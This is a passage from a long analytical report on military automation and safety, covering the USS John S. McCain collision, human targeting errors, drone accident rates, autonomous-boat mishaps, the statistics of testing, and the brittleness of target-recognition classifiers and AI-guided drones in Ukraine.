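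The US Navy mainly blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure. It also found that nobody on the bridge had been properly trained to work the console when steering failed. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the crew had himself received at most an hour of instruction. He and Sanchez both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, put more of the blame on the Navy as an organisation. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), it named poor oversight by the Navy as the probable cause. In detailed findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the NTSB also concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely and that the written instructions on the bridge did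 not explain how to transfer control.

Miller and colleagues report that the Navy later told every captain with this system to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done, which is awkward for its case against him. After the accident, the Navy also surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles to touch screens, and decided to bring throttles back. Ding notes that the Navy had not consulted its own human factors experts during the modernisation.

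All three theories can explain part of what happened:

| Theory | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Several small errors combined within minutes in a crowded strait | Many of the flaws were predictable, and the Navy knew of some beforehand |
| High reliability | The crew was tired, short of staff and poorly trained | An experienced captain bypassed the automation, and this removed a safeguard |
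| Ding's theory | The controls were hard to read, and users had little say in the design | Other destroyers used the system for years without a major accident |

Ding is right that better training would have left the sailors with the same bad screen. But another destroyer, USS Fitzgerald, did not have the new system, and two months earlier it had collided with a cargo ship off Japan, killing seven of its sailors. Some of its crew had reportedly been working 100-hour weeks. Both ships belonged to the Navy that also runs the carriers and SUBSAFE, so good practice in one part of a navy does not automatically spread to the rest. A navy that adopts automation to reduce crew sizes, as this one did, may also lose the people it needs when the automation goes wrong.

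### The human record

The argument that machines may err less than people starts with the errors people make in combat. CNA (2018) published two reports on the subject by its analyst Larry Lewis. The March report, *Redefining Human Control*, drew on American operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which troops mistook civilians for fighters. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent.

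In May 2011, soldiers in the Afghan province of Kunar saw four figures digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a place they had been attacked from before. One figure seemed to have a weapon on its back. The soldiers had come under fire every day for a week and expected it again, so their commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass for their animals with sickles. The attack killed one girl and wounded four, and the youngest victim was six.

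More time and better cameras do not always help. In February 2010 a Predator drone followed two vehicles, and later a third, in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that children were present, but that information never reached the troops on the ground. Helicopters attacked, and the pilots stopped only when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear. There were 23 civilian casualties. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, an American aircraft made at least eight attacks on a company of Marines after its pilot heard that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. American fire killed at least ten Marines.

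Software does not get tired or frightened, or come to expect an attack after a week of them, but it might not have recognised a sickle. Some of these errors were also failures to pass on information, and a machine given the same false report about the bridge might well have attacked the same Marines.

CNA's figures show that human error is common, but they can't serve directly as a benchmark for machines because both are shares of casualties. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often soldiers correctly decided whether to shoot someone, and armies do not count that. The 17 percent is high partly because the Iraqi army inflicted few American casualties.

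One comparison in the March report uses rates. In Afghanistan, drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. This surprised many people, since drones had high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit damage. Lewis attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and says that confidence in the drone's precision had made forces careless in their procedures. He warns that the result applies to that period and place. People controlled those drones remotely, so the result is weak evidence about autonomy, but it shows that a technically better weapon can have a worse record.

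### Why Lewis judged the common fears low-risk

In the August report *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) examined four fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He did not dismiss these as topics for debate, but he saw little risk that they would lead to civilian casualties or fratricide.

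Part of Lewis's reasoning rests on a technical distinction between general AI, which could reason across many subjects as a person does, and narrow AI, which does one job. The fears of catastrophe assume general AI, which he thought was many decades away if it was possible at all. This part of his reasoning has held up poorly because developers have since released general-purpose models that handle a very wide range of tasks. An armed force can therefore no longer assume that all its software will be narrow.

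His other reason is that people control how every weapon is used. Commanders decide where to send it, lawyers review it, planners choose the targets, and rules of engagement limit when anyone may fire. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace responsibility up the chain of command, as they would for a faulty missile. Commanders can also limit a weapon to the settings where it works. Software that can distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner may be useless at distinguishing an insurgent from a farmer with a gun, so commanders should use it for air defence but not in a village.

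The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that such a weapon must be perfectly accurate, because people expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis replies that soldiers do not meet that standard. He prefers one proposed by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which a machine is acceptable if it poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. In the March report he also says that if autonomous weapons proved safer, the laws of war might require states to use them.

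Lewis's example of self-driving cars shows that choosing the right measure is difficult. One early study found that they were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, but were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules and could not anticipate drivers who broke them. Whether they looked safer than human drivers therefore depended on whether one counted all crashes or only those they caused. Lewis concludes that weapons, too, should have to avoid tragedies, and that following the laws of war is only the minimum.

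Lewis thought that the familiar fears about autonomy distracted people from duller problems, such as operators who trust a system too much, tests that do not suit software that learns, and weapons out of radio contact whose mistakes nobody can correct. His finding of low risk therefore depends on armed forces having good safeguards around these systems. A commentary from Newcastle University (2026) argues that the American military spent more than a decade building an infrastructure to avoid civilian casualties, and that the Trump administration has almost totally dismantled it and sidelined or fired the lawyers who advised on targets. If that is right, one of the main reasons for Lewis's 2018 judgement no longer holds for the country he studied most closely.

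So far nobody has shown that AI makes fewer mistakes than people in war. Brett Wilkins, a journalist at Common Dreams, cites Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle who studies military targeting. Jones knows of nothing to show that AI makes mistaken strikes rarer or kills fewer civilians, and he thinks it may do the reverse. This lack of evidence doesn't settle the question, because armed forces have published little that would allow a comparison.

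### When decisions multiply

A machine that passed the test on each decision could still cause more harm overall if it led to many more decisions, just as a larger drone fleet cancelled out better software in the earlier example. In an invented example, a staff working by hand approves 50 targets a day and gets 4 percent wrong, which makes two mistakes a day. With AI, it approves 400 a day and gets 1 percent wrong, which makes four mistakes a day despite the lower error rate.

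Real campaigns have reached this scale. O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which used AI-assisted targeting, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month. At that average of more than 400 a day, a campaign would need an error rate below half a percent to make no more mistakes than the imaginary staff working by hand. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that thousands of suggested targets change the work of the people who approve them and make careful judgement harder. The error rate may therefore rise with the number of targets.

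Supporters could answer that faster strikes save lives by shortening wars. That is possible, but the war with Iran was still going on nearly nine months after it began. They could also say that commanders would have attacked the same places anyway, but more slowly and with worse information. In that case, a lower error rate would be a gain. But if the software leads commanders to strike places they would otherwise have left alone, any mistakes in those strikes add to the harm. Total harm matters under Simpson and Müller's standard, which Lewis favours, because that standard is about risk to the population.

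Lewis now puts less weight on the choice between people and machines. He told O'Connor that civilian harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because without checking, an armed force can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

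Lewis's work on Afghanistan shows what checking can involve. Analysts there went through several hundred incidents, worked out which kinds of operation were harming civilians and why, and repeated the exercise as conditions changed. Lewis writes that commanders used the results to correct a shortcoming that had remained through four earlier versions of their main directive. After changes to planning, training and tactics, the international force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. Similar reviews could catch a bad assumption in targeting software, but they take months, and at the pace of the Iran campaign commanders would have struck thousands more targets before the first findings were ready. Software could do some of the checking sooner, for example by warning that civilians have moved into a target area. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask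 for such features, "so they don't get them".

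## Does operating experience reduce accidents?

The longest accident record for uncrewed systems comes from the US Air Force, which began flying the Predator drone in 1996 and later added the larger Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator control each aircraft from the ground over a radio or satellite link. The record is therefore mostly about remote control, but if practice makes uncrewed systems safer, the effect should be visible here.

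### Predators and Reapers

The Air Force counts Class A mishaps, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cost more than a set amount ($2 million in 2018 and $2.5 million by 2025). The mishap rate is usually the number of these accidents per 100,000 flight hours.

In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, according to figures quoted in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018). The figure for the A-10, a crewed ground-attack jet, was 1.6. By 2011, the Air Force's large drones together had 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 hours. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an Air Force analyst noted that this was lower than the F-16 fighter's rate at the time. The Reaper had its best year in 2017, with four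 serious accidents in 292,000 hours.

| Fiscal year | Uncrewed aircraft | Rate per 100,000 hours | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Predator | 14.2 (aircraft lost) | A-10: 1.6 (aircraft lost) |
| 2011 | Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk | 3.8 | F-16: higher than 3.8 |
| 2017 | Reaper | 1.4 | – |
| 2023 | All Air Force drones | 2.91 | All Air Force crewed aircraft: 1.18 |

Jaussi and Hoffmann object to comparisons like the one in the first row. Accident rates generally fall as any type of aircraft accumulates flight hours. Between 2001 and 2005 the Predator fleet went from about 17,000 hours to 141,000, while the A-10 already had around four million. A fair comparison would match the two aircraft at the same stage of service. The early figures therefore don't prove that flying by remote control is nine times as dangerous as flying from a cockpit.

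People in the Air Force have given different reasons for the decline. Air Force Times (2018) linked it to operators getting more practice, whereas a Safety Center engineer quoted in the magazine credited better design. The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* says the service worked out safe procedures on the Predator and then applied them to later drones. The Predator also had a lot to fix, because the Air Force first bought it as a technology demonstration and rushed it into service, which affected the design of the control stations, the manuals and the early training.

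If crews learn from experience, human error should cause a smaller share of accidents over time. Four studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review suggest that it did. Human factors played a part in 67 percent of 15 Predator accidents from 1999 to 2003, and in 79 percent of a larger set from 1993 to 2003. A third study found crew failures in about half of 95 accidents and near misses up to 2005, and a fourth found human error in 42 percent of 52 serious accidents from 2004 to 2012. But this is weak evidence, because the studies defined error differently and some of their periods overlap. It may also be impossible to separate the effects of practice and redesign, because engineers often learn what to redesign from crews' accidents.

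The improvement stopped around 2018. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) lists three serious Air Force drone accidents that year, six a year from 2019 to 2021, four in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in 2025 by early August. Air Force Times (2024) reported that the 2023 rate was the highest since 2016. With numbers this small, though, one bad year is weak evidence of a trend. If the true average was a little over six a year, chance alone would keep the count between three and nine in about five years out of six. The counts are more consistent with safety levelling off than with it getting steadily worse.

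Two recent Reaper crashes suggest why more practice for crews might not help much. In December 2024, a Reaper's engine stopped driving its propeller over the Mediterranean. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap* reports that the crew worked through their checklists for 16 minutes before bringing the aircraft down in the sea. The manufacturer suspected a ring in the gearbox that had a history of excessive wear. In August 2025, a damaged wire shut off the fuel to another Reaper in the Middle East. The crew had no way to save it, although the pilot had flown 19 times in the previous 30 days and the sensor operator 23 times.

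The second aircraft was on its first mission with a new engine. Investigators found no evidence that the engine change had damaged the wire. However, White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, notes that the Air Force requires a test flight after an engine change on most crewed aircraft but not on uncrewed Reapers.

Accident rates can also rise in an experienced force. The US military's rate of severe aircraft accidents rose 55 percent from 2020 to 2024, and the Marine Corps' rate nearly tripled, according to the Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025) found that Army aviators had become less experienced, especially in the active force. After a service-wide safety campaign in April 2024, the Army's accident rate for the rest of the fiscal year was 0.86, close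 to its earlier average of 0.84. The campaign may have helped, but accident rates often return to normal after a bad period without any intervention.

### What the rates leave out

Accident rates leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reports that American forces lost at least 45 of their roughly 185 Reapers in the first five and a half months of the war with Iran. That is five times the number of serious drone accidents in 2023, the worst recent year. One official said that some of the 45 crashed because the communications link to their operators failed, but it is unclear how many did or whether Iran had jammed the links. A crash caused by jamming would be hard to classify as either an accident or a combat loss.

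A rate per hour also makes aircraft that fly long missions look safer than a rate per flight does. Suppose a drone and a fighter both have three accidents per 100,000 hours. If the drone flies 19-hour missions and the fighter flies two-hour missions, the drone has an accident about once every 1,750 flights and the fighter about once every 16,700. Both rates are valid, but a commander judging the risk of an accident on a single mission needs the rate per flight.

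Finally, the rates cover only expensive aircraft. Crashing a $500 drone into a tree does not count as a Class A mishap, and most drones in today's wars are similarly cheap.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats within weeks of each other. On 23 June 2025, off California, a support boat was towing a vessel made by the American company BlackSea when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers got the captain out, and he declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive reports that a participant had mistakenly sent the vessel a command.

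In July the Navy held another test off California, to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it on the right-hand side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that the boats were made by BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The stalled boat appears to have been a Saronic Corsair, the model that rescued a helicopter crew in the Strait of Hormuz a year later.

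A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including a failure of the boats' onboard systems to communicate properly with autonomy software from outside suppliers. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software was at fault.

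Perrow's theory partly fits these accidents, because one company built the boat, another wrote the software that steered it, and the trouble arose in how the two worked together. But the accidents also seem to reflect inexperience. A more practised team would probably have kept other boats well away from a stalled one and made sure that a boat under tow could not start its engine. The aircraft carrier crews described earlier learned such habits over decades. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do.

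Without knowing how many hours the boats had run, one can't calculate an accident rate from the two accidents to compare with the Reaper's. The Navy was also learning under difficult conditions. BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month, the Navy had fired the admiral in charge of buying them after an inspector upheld a complaint against him, and his office was under review.

Meanwhile, a May 2025 memorandum had cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Steckler, 2026). Nothing links the cuts to the accidents of the following two months, but the cuts left fewer people to look for similar faults in later systems.

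Training, however, expanded. In 2025 the Army started a three-week course on small drones, which it runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps now has six courses lasting two to fifteen days.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Those courses are short by Ukrainian standards. Ukraine has more than 30 drone training centres and trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. Soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective at the front with a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers by watching its camera feed. One analyst he cites thinks at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. The US Army does train the operators of its larger drones for at least a year.

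Ukraine still has many accidents despite its extensive experience with uncrewed systems. Steckler describes a front line crowded with hundreds of systems, where friendly fire and radio interference between friendly units are common. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and without AI help in navigating, only 10 to 20 percent reach their targets. Jamming causes many of the failures, so they do not measure carelessness, but they do suggest that Ukrainian units have used their experience mainly to become more effective and adapt quickly, and have put much less effort into avoiding losses.

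This makes sense for Ukraine, which has cut the time it takes to test and approve an uncrewed system from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that he and his comrades did not worry about faulty equipment: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone that a person steers, but it would be reckless with a large armed boat, whose first failure might sink a ferry.

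Russia has fought the same war and, like Ukraine, makes millions of uncrewed systems a year. Units now fly a growing number of drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control where jamming would cut a radio link. So the forces with the most practice have often responded to failure by strengthening human control, although both countries are also working on autonomy.

China's experience comes from exercises and watching others. In August 2025 its armed forces practised urban combat with drone swarms and "robot wolves", according to CNA, and Chinese researchers are studying the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the attacks on ships in the Red Sea. An exercise can teach crews to launch and recover a swarm safely, but it is less likely to teach them what happens when an enemy takes over their radio frequencies. CNA's survey covers tests, exercises and parades but not losses, so there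 is no good way to check whether China's lack of combat experience has led to more accidents.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the Air Force's record, because the most experienced forces fight in the most dangerous conditions and accept the most losses, while the least experienced have had few chances to fail. A simple ranking by accidents would probably make the most experienced forces look the least safe.

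### Why the US military is slow to learn

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to adopting autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. His best example of wasted experience is the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone that the Army began pairing with Apache attack helicopters in 2014.

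The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Busy helicopter crews had to look away from their own sensors to deal with its faults. Units soon learned this, and some went to war without their Shadows. But the Army promoted officers who reported success, and junior leaders had few ways to say that the pairing did not work. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for sticking with the Shadow, and the programme lasted until 2025.

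None of this was an accident by the Air Force's definition, but the same habits would keep warnings about a dangerous fault from reaching anyone who could fix it. An organisation that rewards persistence can learn very little from thousands of hours of operating a system.

Haste can also leave units unprepared to use new systems. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025, and units received them with no new guidance on their use. Steckler also found that most American training areas lack ranges where soldiers can routinely fly and crash drones as they learn. He wants the military to build such ranges and let soldiers report failing systems anonymously. He also thinks the Pentagon should expand its testing staff, because equipment rushed into service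 before it is ready either puts soldiers at risk or goes unused.

### What testing can prove

Testing is a way to gain experience before lives depend on it, but it takes a surprising number of tests to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a boat has the same unknown chance, p, of failing on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

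(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, which is the 95 percent upper bound.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
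| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |

If one trial fails, the last requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. As Scharre's example showed, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high in a large campaign.

The same rule applies to operating hours if the risk is roughly constant. A new drone boat that has run for 1,000 hours without a serious accident could still have a true rate of 300 per 100,000 hours, about 100 times the rate for Air Force drones in 2023. A navy with only that record would know almost nothing about whether its boats are as safe as a Reaper.

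The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the system will be used. Running the same software through the same harbour 30,000 times does not count as 30,000 independent trials. If all the tests take place in calm water with a clear radio signal, the result applies only to those conditions. Simulations can supply millions of trials cheaply, but they can reproduce only the problems that their designers thought of.

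War provides many realistic trials. At 9,000 drones a day, Ukraine makes 30,000 flights in less than four days. But if it used its 400 or so types equally, each would need more than three and a half years to reach 30,000 flights, and its maker would have changed the software many times by then. The most popular models would reach that number much sooner.

Years of testing don't always prevent accidents either. The US Navy's uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, first flew in 2013, and the Navy spent six more years developing and assessing it before clearing it for operations. A series of accidents in 2020 then grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

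### When experience stops applying

A software update can make both test results and crew habits out of date. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials goes back to zero whenever the software changes in a way that could affect failures. In practice, engineers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but this is harder to do for software trained on data, where a change meant to fix one behaviour can alter others. Steckler describes a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based update in 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, because he was unsure about using the system in combat. His crew went without any improvements in the update but kept a system they understood.

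Peacetime experience can also give false confidence about war. The Switchblade, a small American attack drone, did poorly in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for such heavy jamming. More of the same testing would not have helped. An hour of flying against a unit trying to cut the drone's link, feed its navigation system false positions and fool its camera may be worth more than hundreds of hours over an empty range.

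Lessons transfer better between similar systems. The Air Force could use what it learned on the Predator when it introduced the Reaper, because the two aircraft work in much the same way and the same organisation flew both. Ukraine's experience with drones helped much less when it received American F-16 fighters in August 2024. Its pilots had trained for about a year, but they needed several more months, during which there were crashes linked to pilot error, before they could fly the jets consistently.

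Ukraine's drone boats also differ widely from the American ones. Ukraine's are mostly remote-controlled, cost about $250,000 and often blow up on reaching their target. The US Navy wants boats that steer themselves, travel in groups and come back. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, an American company that builds crewless ships, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the engine intake. On an ordinary ship, sailors clean out the intake and repair any damage. Nobody has a good answer yet for a ship with no sailors, and Ukraine has had little reason to look for one because its boats rarely need to return.

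## How well do algorithms work outside the conditions they were built for?

Target-recognition software often gives no warning when conditions have changed. It can go on labelling objects at the same speed, and with the same high confidence scores, after a new season, sensor or type of enemy equipment has made most of its labels wrong. Soldiers, by contrast, know when they have moved to an unfamiliar front and can take more care.

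### What a classifier learns

An image classifier assigns a picture, or an object in a picture, to a category such as "tank" or "truck". Developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures. The program turns each picture's pixels into a score for every category. A training procedure compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the program's internal settings, often millions of them, so that the correct category scores a little higher next time. After many rounds, the program labels most of the training pictures correctly.

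A program trained this way can rely on any feature that separates the training examples, whether or not a person would use it. If almost all the pictures of missile launchers came from a desert and almost all the pictures of trucks came from towns, a program that had learned only to tell sand from tarmac would do well on those pictures and on test pictures from the same collection. In a snowy field it would abruptly become useless, because the feature it depended on would be gone, even though a launcher looks much the same to a person in snow.

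Armed forces find it hard to collect training images that are varied enough. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who traces brittleness to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. A car company can photograph pedestrians from every side, but Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to photograph that way. Some developers fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones, though this probably helps most with variations they already anticipate.

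According to ARI, the Pentagon's Maven software was of little use for tracking refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because its training images came mainly from the American war in Afghanistan. It improved after satellite images of Ukraine were added to its training set. ARI's source is a podcast interview with Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, and ARI gives no accuracy figures from before or after the change.

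### Why confidence scores mislead

Most classifiers turn their raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula is:

confidence in one category = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all categories)

If a program sorts objects into launchers, trucks and buildings, and an object scores 4, 1 and 1, the confidence in "launcher" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 91 percent. The formula only compares the categories with each other, so a combine harvester that looks slightly like a launcher could also get 91 percent, even though it belongs to none of them. Developers can add checks for unfamiliar objects, which help, but nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up.

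In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program that did well at spotting a single surface-to-surface missile when its sensor had a slanting view. The program was then given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson told Defense One that it was right about 25 percent of the time under these conditions, while its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

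The 90 percent figure was the program's own score, though people sometimes retell the story as if officers had believed the tool was 90 percent accurate. The Air Force published no data from the test, so the only evidence is one official's remark. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so one can't tell which change caused the trouble.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (January 2023) recounts a story from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about software that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded by moving and hiding in ways that were missing from that data.

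The game lasted a single day, Scharre heard about it later from a DARPA official, and he says it does not reflect what such software could do by 2023. Still, what the Marines did was much like the "behavioral hacking" Scharre had warned about. An enemy can therefore cause a distribution shift on purpose. Steckler reports that China is training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's algorithms, and both armies in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage on a large scale.

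### How older systems fail

Systems that run on hand-written rules also fail when conditions change. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army had expected heavy missile attacks and had set up its Patriots to respond with little human involvement. Instead, the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

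The Royal Air Force's inquiry identified several causes of the accident, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the failure of the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States. Because engineers had written the classification rules, other engineers could read them and see why a descending jet might fit them. The Army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode.

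When a trained classifier misidentifies a picture, investigators can reproduce the error by running the picture through it again, and they can cover parts of the picture to see which ones affected the answer. But they will not find a faulty rule to rewrite. Rule-based systems are easier to repair after an accident, but that does not prevent accidents such as the loss of the Tornado and its crew.

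### Why most alarms can be false

The Patriot crews also had to find very few real targets among many friendly aircraft. In the first 30 days, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that the crews might have been expected to counter. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a tiny error rate. But even if the crews had correctly engaged the missiles in all nine attacks, those two mistakes would have made up almost a fifth of their engagements.

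The same arithmetic applies to any classifier that searches for something rare. Suppose that 1 object in 100 is a target, and that a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of targets and 95 percent of everything else. Among 10,000 objects, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are real.

In general, if p is the share of objects that are targets, s is the chance of an alarm for a target and f is the chance of a false alarm for anything else:

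share of alarms that are real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the classifier is used in a new region, where its accuracy on non-targets falls from 95 to 85 percent. Its false alarm rate then triples, from 5 to 15 percent.

| Conditions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range where half the objects are targets | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| Familiar region, 1 target in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
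| New region, 1 target in 100 | 95 | 1,485 | 6% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier with the same accuracy and differ only in the share of targets. An honest demonstration with many tanks in view can therefore mislead buyers about how often the alarms will be right in a war. The last row probably overstates performance, because a classifier in a new region is likely to miss more real targets as well.

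Operators can set the software to raise an alarm only when its score is very high, but then it misses more targets. A second look is often better. If the errors in the two looks were independent, about 78 percent of the objects flagged twice in the familiar region would be real targets, and about 29 percent in the new one. Running the same program on the same view again isn't an independent look, because the program will usually repeat its mistake. A different sensor or a much closer view may provide one. Lewis, quoted by Brookings, points out that an uncrewed platform can move closer and wait because only the machine is at risk.

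The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. An analyst who checks a video and dismisses the alarm loses about a minute, but an autonomous weapon attacks. When a person approves each strike, that person has to reject the 94 in every hundred alarms in the new region that are false, and automation bias makes it harder to catch them all.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most of the AI on Ukrainian attack drones tracks targets that a pilot has already chosen, which is easier than finding them. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. The software then follows the target and steers towards it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. One such module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres (Velhan, 2025, *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*). Operators also choose the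 targets for Russia's Tyuvik drones, which then strike by themselves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

This guidance seems to help a lot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that the guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (autumn 2025), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, reports a similar result for one brigade that used his products.

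| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Manufacturer's preliminary figures for one brigade |

Neither source presents a dataset, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on the pilots' skill. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance. In November 2024 The Christian Science Monitor cited a Ukrainian official who gave the same range for most units and as low as 10 percent for new pilots. If guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, a새 pilot who started at 10 percent would hit more than seven times as often, while a unit that started at 40 percent would not quite double its rate.

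The early figures also came from a very small part of the force. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 were AI-enhanced. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in an interview with Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Units that try a new module first may be keener or more skilled than average, so the results could get worse as the technology spreads, but they could also improve as developers fix early faults.

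For *Robot war is delayed*, Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers in the first half of 2025. They concluded that the drones did very well on the training ground but had mixed results in battle. One manufacturer said cheap cameras could not make out targets at 500 metres and the software handled moving targets poorly. A drone operator said jamming often stopped a drone before it got close enough for the pilot to mark a target.

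Where the counting starts may explain part of the gap between these accounts and the best figures. Suppose half of the drones get close enough to lock on, and 75 percent of those hit. The hit rate is 75 percent counted from lock-on and about 38 percent counted from launch. A manufacturer selling a guidance module has good reason to prefer the first number, but a soldier who has to carry the drones forward cares about the second.

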